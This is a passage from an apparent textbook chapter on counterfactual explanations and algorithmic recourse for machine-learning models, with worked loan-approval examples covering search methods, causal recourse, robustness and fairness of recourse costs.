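None of the tests is sufficient. Random noise passes the randomisation test, and a program that outlines objects without using the network scores well on overlap. Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but deletion, insertion and ROAR all use only the order of the pixels. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order have identical curves, even if one gives the dog's head twice the attribution of its body and the other gives it a hundred times as much.

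Infidelity does test the attribution values, but for most networks no map can get a perfect result. Hiding the dog's body lowers the network's score by 0.4 and hiding its legs lowers it by 0.3, so attributions of 0.4 and 0.3 predict a fall of 0.7 when both are hidden. The actual fall is 0.4 because the network still recognises the head.

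## Searching for a counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations are easy to check, but good ones are harder to find. The toy lender would approve infinitely many applications, so a program needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to look for the input x′ that is closest to the original input x and makes the model f give a desired output y′.

### The objective

Wachter and colleagues turned this rule into a single quantity to minimise:

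λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and d is the distance from the original input. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the examples stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input, so any optimiser that can train the network can also run this search. The number λ sets how much the gap counts against the distance. The program finds the best x′ for a low λ, raises λ and searches again, until the output is close enough to the target. (Some later papers attach λ to the distance instead, in which case it has to fall.)

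For the refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 5 and a target score of 0, the search goes as follows if d is the squared straight-line distance:

| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 180 | 31.8 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 1,980 | 31.98 | 1.04 | −0.01 |

The solutions approach an income of 32 and a debt of 1 but don't quite reach them. The lender would still refuse every application in the table, so in practice the target should lie slightly beyond the threshold.

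With a neural network, the search may also stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from several random inputs, kept the best result, and suggested offering the others as alternative explanations. Restarting makes a poor result less likely, but a closer counterfactual may still exist.

### Three distances and three explanations

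As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the MAD is 10. It would still be 10 if the richest applicant earned 900. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less if the feature varies a lot between people.

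Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt. These are the distances from the refused applicant to three applications that the lender would only just approve:

| Income | Debt | Straight-line distance | Absolute change | Absolute change divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The closest counterfactual is an income of 32 with a debt of 1 when measured by straight-line distance. It is a debt of 0 when measured by absolute change, because a pound of debt moves the score twice as far as a pound of income. It is an income of 40 after scaling, because ten thousand pounds is an ordinary difference between two incomes, while five thousand is a large difference between two debts. The model and the applicant are the same in all three columns, so the choice of distance is part of the explanation, and anyone who receives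 a "closest" counterfactual needs to know how the program measured closeness. The scaled result also depends on the other applicants. If the MAD of debt were 6 instead of 2, paying off the debt would have a scaled distance of 0.83 and would replace the higher income as the closest counterfactual.

Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to alter few features. Each further unit of change to a feature adds the same amount to the sum, so the program puts the whole change into the feature that moves the score furthest relative to the amount added. With squared changes, each further unit adds more than the last, which favours spreading small changes over many features. Wachter and colleagues preferred few changes because they are easier to communicate.

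### Law students and diabetes risk

Their first test used the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. They asked what would have to differ for a student to get the average prediction, which is 0. Here are the results for two students:

| Distance | White student, predicted 0.54 | Black student, predicted −0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| (Original data) | grades 3.7, exam 48.0 | grades 3.3, exam 28.0 |
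| Squared changes | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | grades 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | grades 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

The white student's prediction was above average, so her counterfactual had a lower exam score. Without scaling, the search treated a change of five grade points as no larger than a change of five exam points, and it produced grades that no student could have. When changes were scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the search did not change the grades.

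Race needed separate treatment because the data code it as 0 or 1, but an optimiser that treated it as an ordinary number returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result. The counterfactuals for both Black students in their sample of five changed race to white, and none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race. This approach becomes laborious with more yes-or-no features, since ten of them have 1,024 combinations.

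The second test used a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight measurements. The target score was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range of the training data. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. Another would have needed both a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

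### Several counterfactuals at once

Someone who wants several counterfactuals to choose from can't rely on random restarts, which often lead to the same one. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for a whole set together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

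where K is a table with the entry 1 / (1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, the determinant det(K) is 1 − k², where k is the entry for the pair. If they are identical, k is 1 and the determinant is 0. For incomes and debts of (40, 5) and (30, 0), with distance as the average of the two scaled changes, it is 0.87. For (40, 5) and (39, 4.5), which are nearly the same advice, it is 0.28. Subtracting the determinant therefore rewards sets whose members differ.

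Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared error. For a model that outputs a probability, a squared error with a target of 1 keeps pushing the input after the decision has changed. Their penalty is max(0, 1 − score) when the desired decision is approval. On the toy lender's scale, it is 2 for the refused applicant, 1 at the threshold and 0 for any score of 1 or more. After the search, an optional step takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays reversed.

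They tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per person. On the bail data, random restarts also produced ten per person, but most were duplicates or failed to change the decision. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original, which is hard to avoid when they must also differ from each other. Its success rate also varies with the data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that 100% of DiCE's outputs were valid on two credit datasets, but only 68% to 99% on hospital triage data. Researchers still use DiCE as a standard baseline, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

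A set of counterfactuals can also show roughly where the decision boundary lies. Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original case and its counterfactuals. The classifier gives any new case the same decision as the nearest of these. With ten counterfactuals or fewer, it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as accurately as LIME, which fits its weighted sum to 5,000 samples.

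### Exact solvers

DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues both follow gradients, so they can't be used on decision trees. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient there is zero. But the closest counterfactual for a tree can be found exactly by checking each region where it gives the desired outcome. Suppose a second lender's tree approves anyone with an income of at least 35 and a debt of at most 8, and anyone with a lower income and a debt of at most 2. For our applicant, the closest point in the first region has an income of 35, at a scaled distance of 0.5, and the closest point in the second has a debt of 2, at a distance of 1.5. The tree approves no one outside these regions, so an income of 35 is certainly the closest counterfactual.

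Models that combine many trees have far more regions. With 100 trees of ten regions each, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, although most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. An exact solver uses *branch and bound* to avoid checking every combination. It divides the combinations into groups, calculates a minimum distance for each group, and discards any group whose minimum exceeds the distance of the best counterfactual found so far. When no groups remain, the solver has proved that no closer counterfactual exists, though this can take a very long time for a large model.

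*Mixed-integer programming* extends this to data in which some features can take any value and others only whole numbers, so race is 0 or 1 from the start. Chris Russell used it to find diverse counterfactuals for models that are weighted sums. In a comparison by Mothilal and colleagues, his method found at most four counterfactuals for anyone in the bail data.

The proof holds only for the distance and constraints the user wrote down. For an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 5, the closest approved application by plain absolute change has a debt of −5. An exact solver will return it unless the user has ruled out negative debts.

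### Realistic counterfactuals

Limits on single features can rule out a negative debt, but not an unlikely combination of ordinary values. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that a counterfactual should lie where there are many real cases and be reachable by a path through real cases. One reason is that classifiers are less reliable where data are sparse, so a borrower who reaches a counterfactual there may get the loan and then default.

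FACE treats every case in the training data as a point on a map and connects those that are close together. Each connection has a cost:

cost = −log(density of cases at the midpoint) × length

A step of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 at a density of 0.5 and 4.6 at a density of 0.01, so a path through the denser region can be more than six times as long and still have a lower total weight. A standard route-finding algorithm then searches for the path with the lowest total weight to any case that has the desired decision and meets the user's minimum levels of confidence and density. On images of handwritten digits, one such path led from a zero through a series of other zeros to an eight.

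The end point is always a real case, so it can occur. However, the path runs through different people, each similar to the next, and doesn't show that any one person has travelled it. The method also needs a lot of memory, because the number of pairs of cases grows with the square of the number of cases. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran FACE on only a fraction of its data for this reason. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another, to measure the likelihood of each stretch of a continuous path.

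Other methods add a realism term to the objective. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines distance, the number of changed features, penalties for breaking causal rules, and the *local outlier factor*. This factor compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. It is about 1 for an ordinary point and much larger for an isolated one. In the paper's definition, the neighbours are other counterfactuals, so a low value shows that a counterfactual resembles the rest of the output, which is weaker evidence of realism than resemblance to real cases.

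### Counterfactuals unconnected to any real case

A model sometimes has isolated pockets of input where no training case supports its decision. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path that doesn't cross the decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same decision. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket is unjustified. They worry that a doctor could receive an explanation of a diagnosis that rests on no actual patient.

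To measure the risk, they drew many random points around each test case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other decision. They checked which of the counterfactuals among these points connected to real cases through a chain of short steps. Depending on the data and the model, 29% to 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 26.6% of the counterfactuals around a test case were unjustified.

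Search methods land in these pockets less often than that might suggest. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on the cases most prone to this problem, in which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals they found were justified, and the lowest figure on any dataset was 63%.

A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. The toy lender's approved applications form one connected region, so every counterfactual in it is justified, including one with a debt of −5. An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful, because the model does give that decision. It is bad advice for an applicant, but a developer would want to know about the pocket it lies in.

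### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly so that the model's output changes although the right answer does not. Searching for one is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues called the small image changes computed by DeepFool, a well-known attack, "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two coincide. If the score is a weighted sum with weights w, the smallest change in straight-line distance that closes a gap of m is

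change = (m / |w|²) × w

For the refused applicant, m is 1 and |w|² is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05, so the change is 20 × (0.10, −0.20), or 2 more income and 4 less debt. This is the counterfactual from the start of the section and also the step that DeepFool takes. For a nonlinear network, DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the method of Wachter and colleagues matches DeepFool and another attack for particular settings of their weights, if a weighted sum describes the model near the input. They also derived limits on how much the results can differ with other settings.

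Researchers disagree about whether and how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues pointed to the distance measure, since attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, and to realism, since the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real photographs. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider the two formally equivalent and locate the difference in what the features mean, since a person can interpret a change in income but not a change in 10,000 pixel values.

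Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that these differences depend on what the user wants. An attacker may want realistic inputs too, and people also attack models that use tables of meaningful features. In one of his examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He proposes that the essential difference is misclassification, because the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may be right about a counterfactual. A classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but someone could still produce a counterfactual by altering a picture of a 3 until it became a 9. Freiesleben's thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2023), accordingly describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the thing it is meant to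 predict.

The argument shows that the two concepts differ, but applying the distinction requires knowing the right answer. Anyone can see which digit an image shows, but nobody knows at the time of a loan decision whether the applicant would repay. The claim about the pets is clearly adversarial, while an income of 40 is adversarial only if people with that income and a debt of 5 are bad risks. The search program can't check this, because it has access only to the model.

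Freiesleben's second, less important criterion is closeness. A counterfactual that changes more than necessary can mislead as an explanation, though it would still work as an attack. If it changes both income and gender when income alone would have been enough, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender mattered. Applied strictly, this criterion excludes most members of a DiCE set and many of FACE's results, though Freiesleben accepts that such inputs may still be useful explanations.

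### Measures of quality

Comparisons of search methods often use four measures. *Validity* is the share of outputs that change the decision, and Mothilal and colleagues count duplicates only once. *Proximity* is the average distance from the original, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. *Sparsity* is the share of features left unchanged, which is ½ for the counterfactual with an income of 40 and 0 for the one with an income of 32 and a debt of 1. *Realism* has no agreed formula, and researchers use density estimates, the local outlier factor or the distance to real cases.

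A method does well on the distance it minimises, so comparing methods by proximity partly tests whether they define distance the same way. Mothilal and colleagues deliberately used somewhat different formulas for the search and the evaluation. They also stress that measures like proximity can't replace experiments with people.

### Requirements that conflict

Some requirements for counterfactual explanations are incompatible, whatever the search method. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine axioms for methods that produce counterfactuals and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can always return an explanation that contains only values the case doesn't already have and guarantees a different decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a model approves a case only if exactly one of two features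 is present, and a case has neither. Adding one feature reverses the decision only if the other stays absent, and adding both changes nothing, so no explanation offers the guarantee.

The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a model that suggests an outing for a friend whose hobby is climbing, skiing or reading. The model suggests the beach if the day is hot. It suggests the mountain if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema.

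| Type | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | The beach requires a hot day. | no |
| Local necessary reason | On a mild day with a climber, any other temperature would change the decision. | no |
| Global sufficient reason | A friend who likes reading never gets the mountain. | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | On a freezing day with a reader, heat would change the decision, whatever her hobby. | no |
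| Credulous sufficient reason | On a freezing day with a reader, a liking for skiing would change the decision if the temperature stayed the same. | yes |

Nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, including every method that picks the closest input by some distance. Such a reason holds only while everything else stays the same. An income of 40 is enough for our applicant at a debt of 5, but if her debt has risen to 6 by the time she earns that much, she scores −0.2 and the lender refuses her again. If the lender accepted no application with a debt above 20, an income of 70 would be a sceptical sufficient reason, because it would be enough at any permitted debt, but it is 30 more than she needs at a debt of 5.

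Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and few. But they hardly ever exist for a refused loan. A necessary reason would have to name features that would lead to approval if changed to any other values, and the lender would still refuse an applicant who earned less or owed more.

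## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can act on

A refused applicant may want *recourse*, the ability to get a better decision later by changing things within her power. The closest counterfactual can be useless for this. It may require her to be ten years younger, give up half a credit card or get a pay rise that is out of her reach. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), pointed out that a counterfactual works as advice only under several easily overlooked assumptions. One is that each change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.

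### Changes within a person's power

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to such changes. For a person with features x, they look for the change a that solves

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a in A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes open to her. An *immutable feature*, such as age, has to keep its value. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and others have to remain whole numbers.

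The method works for models whose score is a weighted sum. It lists the permitted changes to each feature, gives each change a yes-or-no variable, and allows at most one "yes" per feature. A standard solver for integer programs then finds the easiest combination of changes that reaches the threshold. This took less than a tenth of a second per person. Suppose the toy lender's applicant can change her income and debt in steps of £1,000 but can't expect a pay rise of more than £6,000. She then can't reach an income of 40. The applications that would just reach the threshold have an income of 30 with no debt, 32 with a debt of 1, 34 with a debt of 2, or 36 with a debt of 3.

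Ustun and colleagues compare such options by changes in percentiles. A score of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. This measure assumes that the distribution of the data shows how hard it is to change one feature compared with another, which is another assumption that Barocas and colleagues identified. Climbing 25 percentiles in income may be much harder for her than climbing 25 percentiles in savings. Barocas and colleagues also questioned the assumption that changing a feature affects only the decision at hand. A second job may get her the loan but take up the time she needs to finish a degree.

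To offer several options, the program solves the problem repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features it has already used. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a *flipset*. For one person whom a credit model refused, it contained five options:

| Most recent payment (now $0) | Months with a zero balance (now 1) | Months with low spending (now 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $790 | no change | no change |
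| $515 | 2 | no change |
| no change | 4 | no change |
| $775 | no change | 5 |
| $500 | 2 | 5 |

If no permitted combination reaches the threshold, the solver proves that the person has no recourse. Suppose the toy lender also subtracted 5 points from anyone who had ever defaulted on a loan. An applicant with a past default would need an income of 80 even if she had no debt, and if she could earn at most 60, the lender would refuse her whatever she did. A gradient-based search that finds no solution can't prove this, because it may have missed one. The proof depends on the income limit of 60. Ustun and colleagues advise setting such limits generously and treating a very high cost as a warning sign.

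One test of the method used data about 30,000 credit card holders and models with different penalties for relying on many features. A stronger penalty barely affected accuracy, but it removed features that people could change. Some people lost all recourse, and the median cost for those who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Those without recourse were held back by a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would restore a route to approval, although immutable features sometimes make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate.

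In another experiment, they trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another only on those aged 35 or over. Both approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A lender that trains its model on existing customers could therefore make approval much harder for newcomers, even if it chose no feature for that purpose.

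### Effects of one change on other features

Someone who gets a pay rise may also pay off some debt, but so far changing one feature has left the others as they were. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore replaces feature changes with *interventions* in a causal model. In this model, each feature has an equation that computes it from its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. An intervention sets one feature to a new value, and the equations update the features that depend on it.

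Suppose that each extra £1,000 of income lowers a person's debt by £100, according to the equation

debt = 7 − 0.1 × income + remainder

The calculation for our applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, has three steps:

1. Find her remainder. The equation gives a debt of 4 at her income, and she owes 5, so the remainder is 1.
2. Set her income to a new value z.
3. Work out the consequences. Her debt becomes 8 − 0.1z, and her score becomes 0.10z − 0.20 × (8 − 0.1z) − 3, which is 0.12z − 4.6.

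The score reaches 0 at an income of about 38.33. She needs a rise of about £8,330 instead of £10,000, because her debt falls to about £4,170 at the same time.

Advice that ignores causes can also fail. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income leads people to borrow another £200. A rise of £10,000 would then leave her with a debt of £7,000 and a score of −0.4, and she would need a rise of about £16,670 instead.

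Karimi and colleagues proved that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than making the changes in the closest counterfactual. They also compared the two on a German credit dataset, in which one 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The closest counterfactual would have required him to wait six years, until he was 38. The least-effort intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 refused people, following the closest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. The researchers estimated the causal equations behind these figures from the data by linear regression, so the results show how much accounting for causes could matter, not what happened to real borrowers.

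An action can also change several features directly. Barocas and colleagues gave the example of taking a better-paid job, which raises a person's income but resets her length of employment to zero. Karimi and colleagues acknowledged that their method, which treats each action as an intervention on one feature, does not yet cover such cases.

### When the causal model is wrong

A lender rarely knows the true equations. If it tells our applicant to earn £8,330 more because it expects her debt to fall as a result, but the debt stays at 5, her score will be −0.17 and the lender will refuse her again.

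More data can't always prevent this. Suppose a trial gives half its participants a pay rise, and afterwards half the people in each group have high debts. The rise may have affected nobody's debts, or it may have lowered some people's debts and raised those of an equal number of others. The trial can't show which, because nobody can live both with and without the rise. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that recourse can't be guaranteed in general without the true equations, however much data the lender has. The exception is an action on a feature that affects no other feature.

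Their solution is to aim for a high probability of success. Instead of a single set of equations, they consider many that fit the data and require

average predicted probability of approval ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation

so that greater uncertainty demands a larger safety margin. A second method assumes less about the equations and uses the average effect of an action on similar people. They tested both on artificial loan applications generated from known equations. The table shows the results for a logistic regression model, with costs measured relative to the range of each feature:

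| Method | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Many possible sets of equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The advice from a single set of equations usually failed. It required almost as much change as the correct advice, which suggests that it often stopped just short of the decision boundary. With two other kinds of model, it worked for 80% to 94% of people. The safety margin increased the required change by 14%, and the method based on similar people increased it by 50%. Both methods still require knowledge of which features affect which others, and both assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once.

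### Whether the advice still works later

A pay rise or a repaid debt can take years, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues counted the model's stability among the hidden assumptions. A closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the decision boundary, so any shift against the applicant undoes it. If new data lower the toy lender's weight for income from 0.10 to 0.09, an applicant who has reached an income of 40 scores −0.4. A lender that expects the weight to stay between 0.09 and 0.11 could instead recommend an income of 44.4. That advice would still hold after retraining within those limits, but the applicant would need a rise of £14,400 instead of £10,000. ROAR, a widely used robust method, similarly optimises for the worst model within a specified range.

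People may also carry out advice imperfectly. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) mentions research on people who complete only part of a recommended change and then need new advice. Overshooting can also be a problem, because advice to earn *at least* 40 assumes that the score never falls as income rises. Barocas and colleagues noted that this need not hold for complex models. A person may also unknowingly change a feature that the advice left out, so Ustun and colleagues suggest telling people which other features must stay the same, or building in a margin against such changes. Even someone who follows the advice exactly may be approved at a high interest rate, which advice about a yes-or-no decision does not reveal.

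The lender might also have chosen a different model. Several equally accurate models can decide the same case differently, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured its effect on recourse using 24 similarly accurate logistic regression models of German credit data. The people in the test had been refused by at least half of the models, and each had a fixed limit on how much they could change their features. On average, 92.5% of them could get approval from a single model within that limit. For 64.4%, this was possible with every model, though not necessarily through the same changes. Only 57.2% could get approval from all 24 models with one set of changes within the limit.

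Jabbari's method for finding such a change, ORPM, is a repeated game. In each round, the program finds the change that does best against a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models that the change satisfied least. It found a common change for 57.1% of people, almost the maximum possible. When the limit on how much a person could change was two and a half times as large, it succeeded for 99.7%, so most of the difficulty came from that limit rather than from contradictions between the models.

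In a test with five decision trees on data about reoffending, the smallest change that satisfied one tree satisfied all five for only 43.0% of people, compared with 62.5% for ORPM on the same budget. But a change that works for known models may fail on new ones. On another credit dataset, every change that ORPM recommended satisfied all 24 linear models it had accounted for, but none satisfied all 50 new ones. ElliCE, which is designed for a whole region of possible models, succeeded in 99% of these cases. Requiring a change to satisfy all 50 models is a severe test, because an applicant will probably face only one of them.

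### Whether following the advice helps

Following the advice can get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. Two of the options in the flipset above involve one month *less* of low spending. Another flipset, which Ustun and colleagues computed for a woman in the German data, includes getting a telephone. Having a telephone may have been correlated with reliable repayment in the data, but getting one is unlikely to make anyone a better borrower.

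*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König et al., 2021) distinguishes changing a prediction from improving the outcome it is meant to predict. It proposes recommending only actions that do both or, as a simpler rule, only actions that affect the causes of the outcome. Such advice should also last longer. If many refused loan applicants buy telephones, owning one will stop predicting repayment, and a retrained model will give it less weight. Paying off debt should continue to count if debt causes defaults.

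Under this restriction, the applicant may have to give up an easy route to a loan for a harder one. The lender must also know what causes repayment, in addition to how the features affect one another. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a model rewards gaming by calculating how much effort recourse takes when people can change only features that affect creditworthiness, then how much less it takes when they can also change features that are easy to manipulate.

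Advice can make a classifier's decisions less accurate overall even when the people who follow it genuinely improve, as Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven proved in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023). Suppose a lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying and minimizes its mistakes by approving those with a probability of at least 50%. It refuses 400 people who each have a 20% chance of repaying. About 80 of them would have repaid, so it makes about 80 mistakes. Now suppose it tells all 400 how to reach the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50%, and they all do so and are approved. If their improvement is genuine, about 200 will default, so the lender makes about 200 mistakes. If they have only gamed the score, their chance of repaying is still 20%, and it makes about 320.

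This happens because an accurate classifier is least certain at the boundary. Advice that takes people well past it would avoid the problem, but they would have to change much more. If the 400 applicants reached a repayment probability of 90%, the lender would make only 40 mistakes. Counting mistakes also gives a wrongly refused loan and a default equal weight. In the case of genuine improvement, 200 people get a loan and repay it, where before nobody in the group got one. Whether that outweighs 200 defaults depends on what a default costs the borrower and the lender. Fokkema and colleagues also found that a lender who has to offer recourse can have an incentive to choose a different classifier in advance, which leaves its applicants worse off.

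### Unequal costs of recourse

A model can approve two groups at the same rate and still make it harder for refused members of one group to get approved later. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists two ways to compare groups, by how difficult recourse is and by how many people have access to it. In the German data, Ustun and colleagues found that the difficulty of recourse differed between men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender.

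Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, studied the cost for mortgages. For a model that uses a weighted sum, with weights wⱼ and a difficulty cⱼ for each feature, the smallest effort that closes a gap of m in the score is

effort = m / √(Σ wⱼ² / cⱼ)

With every difficulty set to 1, this is the straight-line distance to the decision boundary, which is about 4.5 for our applicant. Fang and colleagues compared the average effort of refused women and men in data on 9,195 mortgages. The two groups had almost identical repayment rates and credit scores. The model approved both at nearly the same rate, yet the women it refused were further from approval than the men it refused. The difference varied considerably between five runs of the experiment. The data contain only mortgages that lenders had granted, so the "refused" applicants are people who received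 loans but whom the model would have turned down.

Fang and colleagues penalised the gap during training, which shrank it by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A version that took causes into account reduced the gap by more than 90%, but it predicted defaults less well and increased the lender's expected losses.

However, a smaller gap does not necessarily make approval easier for anyone. Suppose two refused women are at distances of 4 and 6 from the boundary, an average of 5. If the lender raises its threshold by a distance of 1, their distances become 5 and 7, and a woman who was exactly on the boundary is now refused, at a distance of 1. The average among refused women falls to 4.3, although all three are worse off. Fang and colleagues suggest that their penalty may tighten the standard for borderline applicants, so an audit should report approval rates and individual distances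 along with the average.

The size of the gap also depends on how much people can change. With Jabbari's robust advice, the difference in success rates between people under 40 and older people in one credit dataset fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points when the budget for changes doubled. In the reoffending data, doubling the budget raised the difference between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Both estimates are uncertain, but they show that comparing groups at only one budget can be misleading.

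### Advice for a particular person

A rule that everyone can raise their income is wrong for someone who cares for a sick parent. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a doctoral thesis, treats the cost of a change as subjective, and people explore possible changes with an interactive tool instead of receiving a fixed list. The thesis also counts the time a change takes to have an effect as part of its cost, since advice that works only after several years may be of little use to someone who needs a loan now.

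Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking each person, before the search starts, to mark the features she can't change and rank the others by difficulty. They tested the effect on artificial loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They compared an exact search, which accepted only realistic results, with iCARMA, a neural network that produces advice much faster but favours realistic results without requiring them. A result counts as realistic if it is at least as likely in the data as the person's current profile.

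| Features the person can change | Exact search: advice works | iCARMA: advice works | iCARMA: result is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

A system that assumes everyone can change all four features would appear to help almost everybody. For people who can change only two, the exact search finds realistic advice in about half of cases, and iCARMA maintains its success rate largely by recommending improbable combinations. Asking people only to rank the features causes fewer problems, but they also need a way to say which features they can't change. Even when the exact search took rankings into account, it advised between 39% and 49% of people to change the feature they least wanted to change. Budde and colleagues generated the preferences at random, so the figures don't measure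 how many real applicants face such limits.

They also showed how these limits can create inequality that an ordinary audit would miss. They randomly assigned a race to each artificial applicant, so race had no connection with income, savings or the lender's decision. Each applicant could change only two features. For 90% of the white applicants but only 5% of the others, these tended to be income and savings. For the rest of both groups, they tended to be the amount and duration of the loan. As a result, recourse was harder for some races than others, and hardest for non-white women. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could help people for whom no feasible change is enough, though this might give applicants a reason to exaggerate what they can't do.

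## Counterfactual explanations for images and text

Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images and text than for loan applications, because a single pixel or letter means nothing on its own. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level out of 255, in the right direction, raises the score of another class by 0.0001. Changing all of them this way raises the score by 15, and nobody can see the difference. Repainting a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by 100 levels raises the score by only 12, and the resulting image is visibly different and nine times as far from the original in straight-line distance. A search for the closest counterfactual therefore returns an adversarial example, which differs from the original only by invisible noise.

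The usual remedy is to search only among realistic images, using a *generative model*, a network trained on many examples to produce new images of the same kind. As with inpainted saliency maps, the explanation then depends on two networks, and the generator can add or leave out things for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Swapping regions between two photographs

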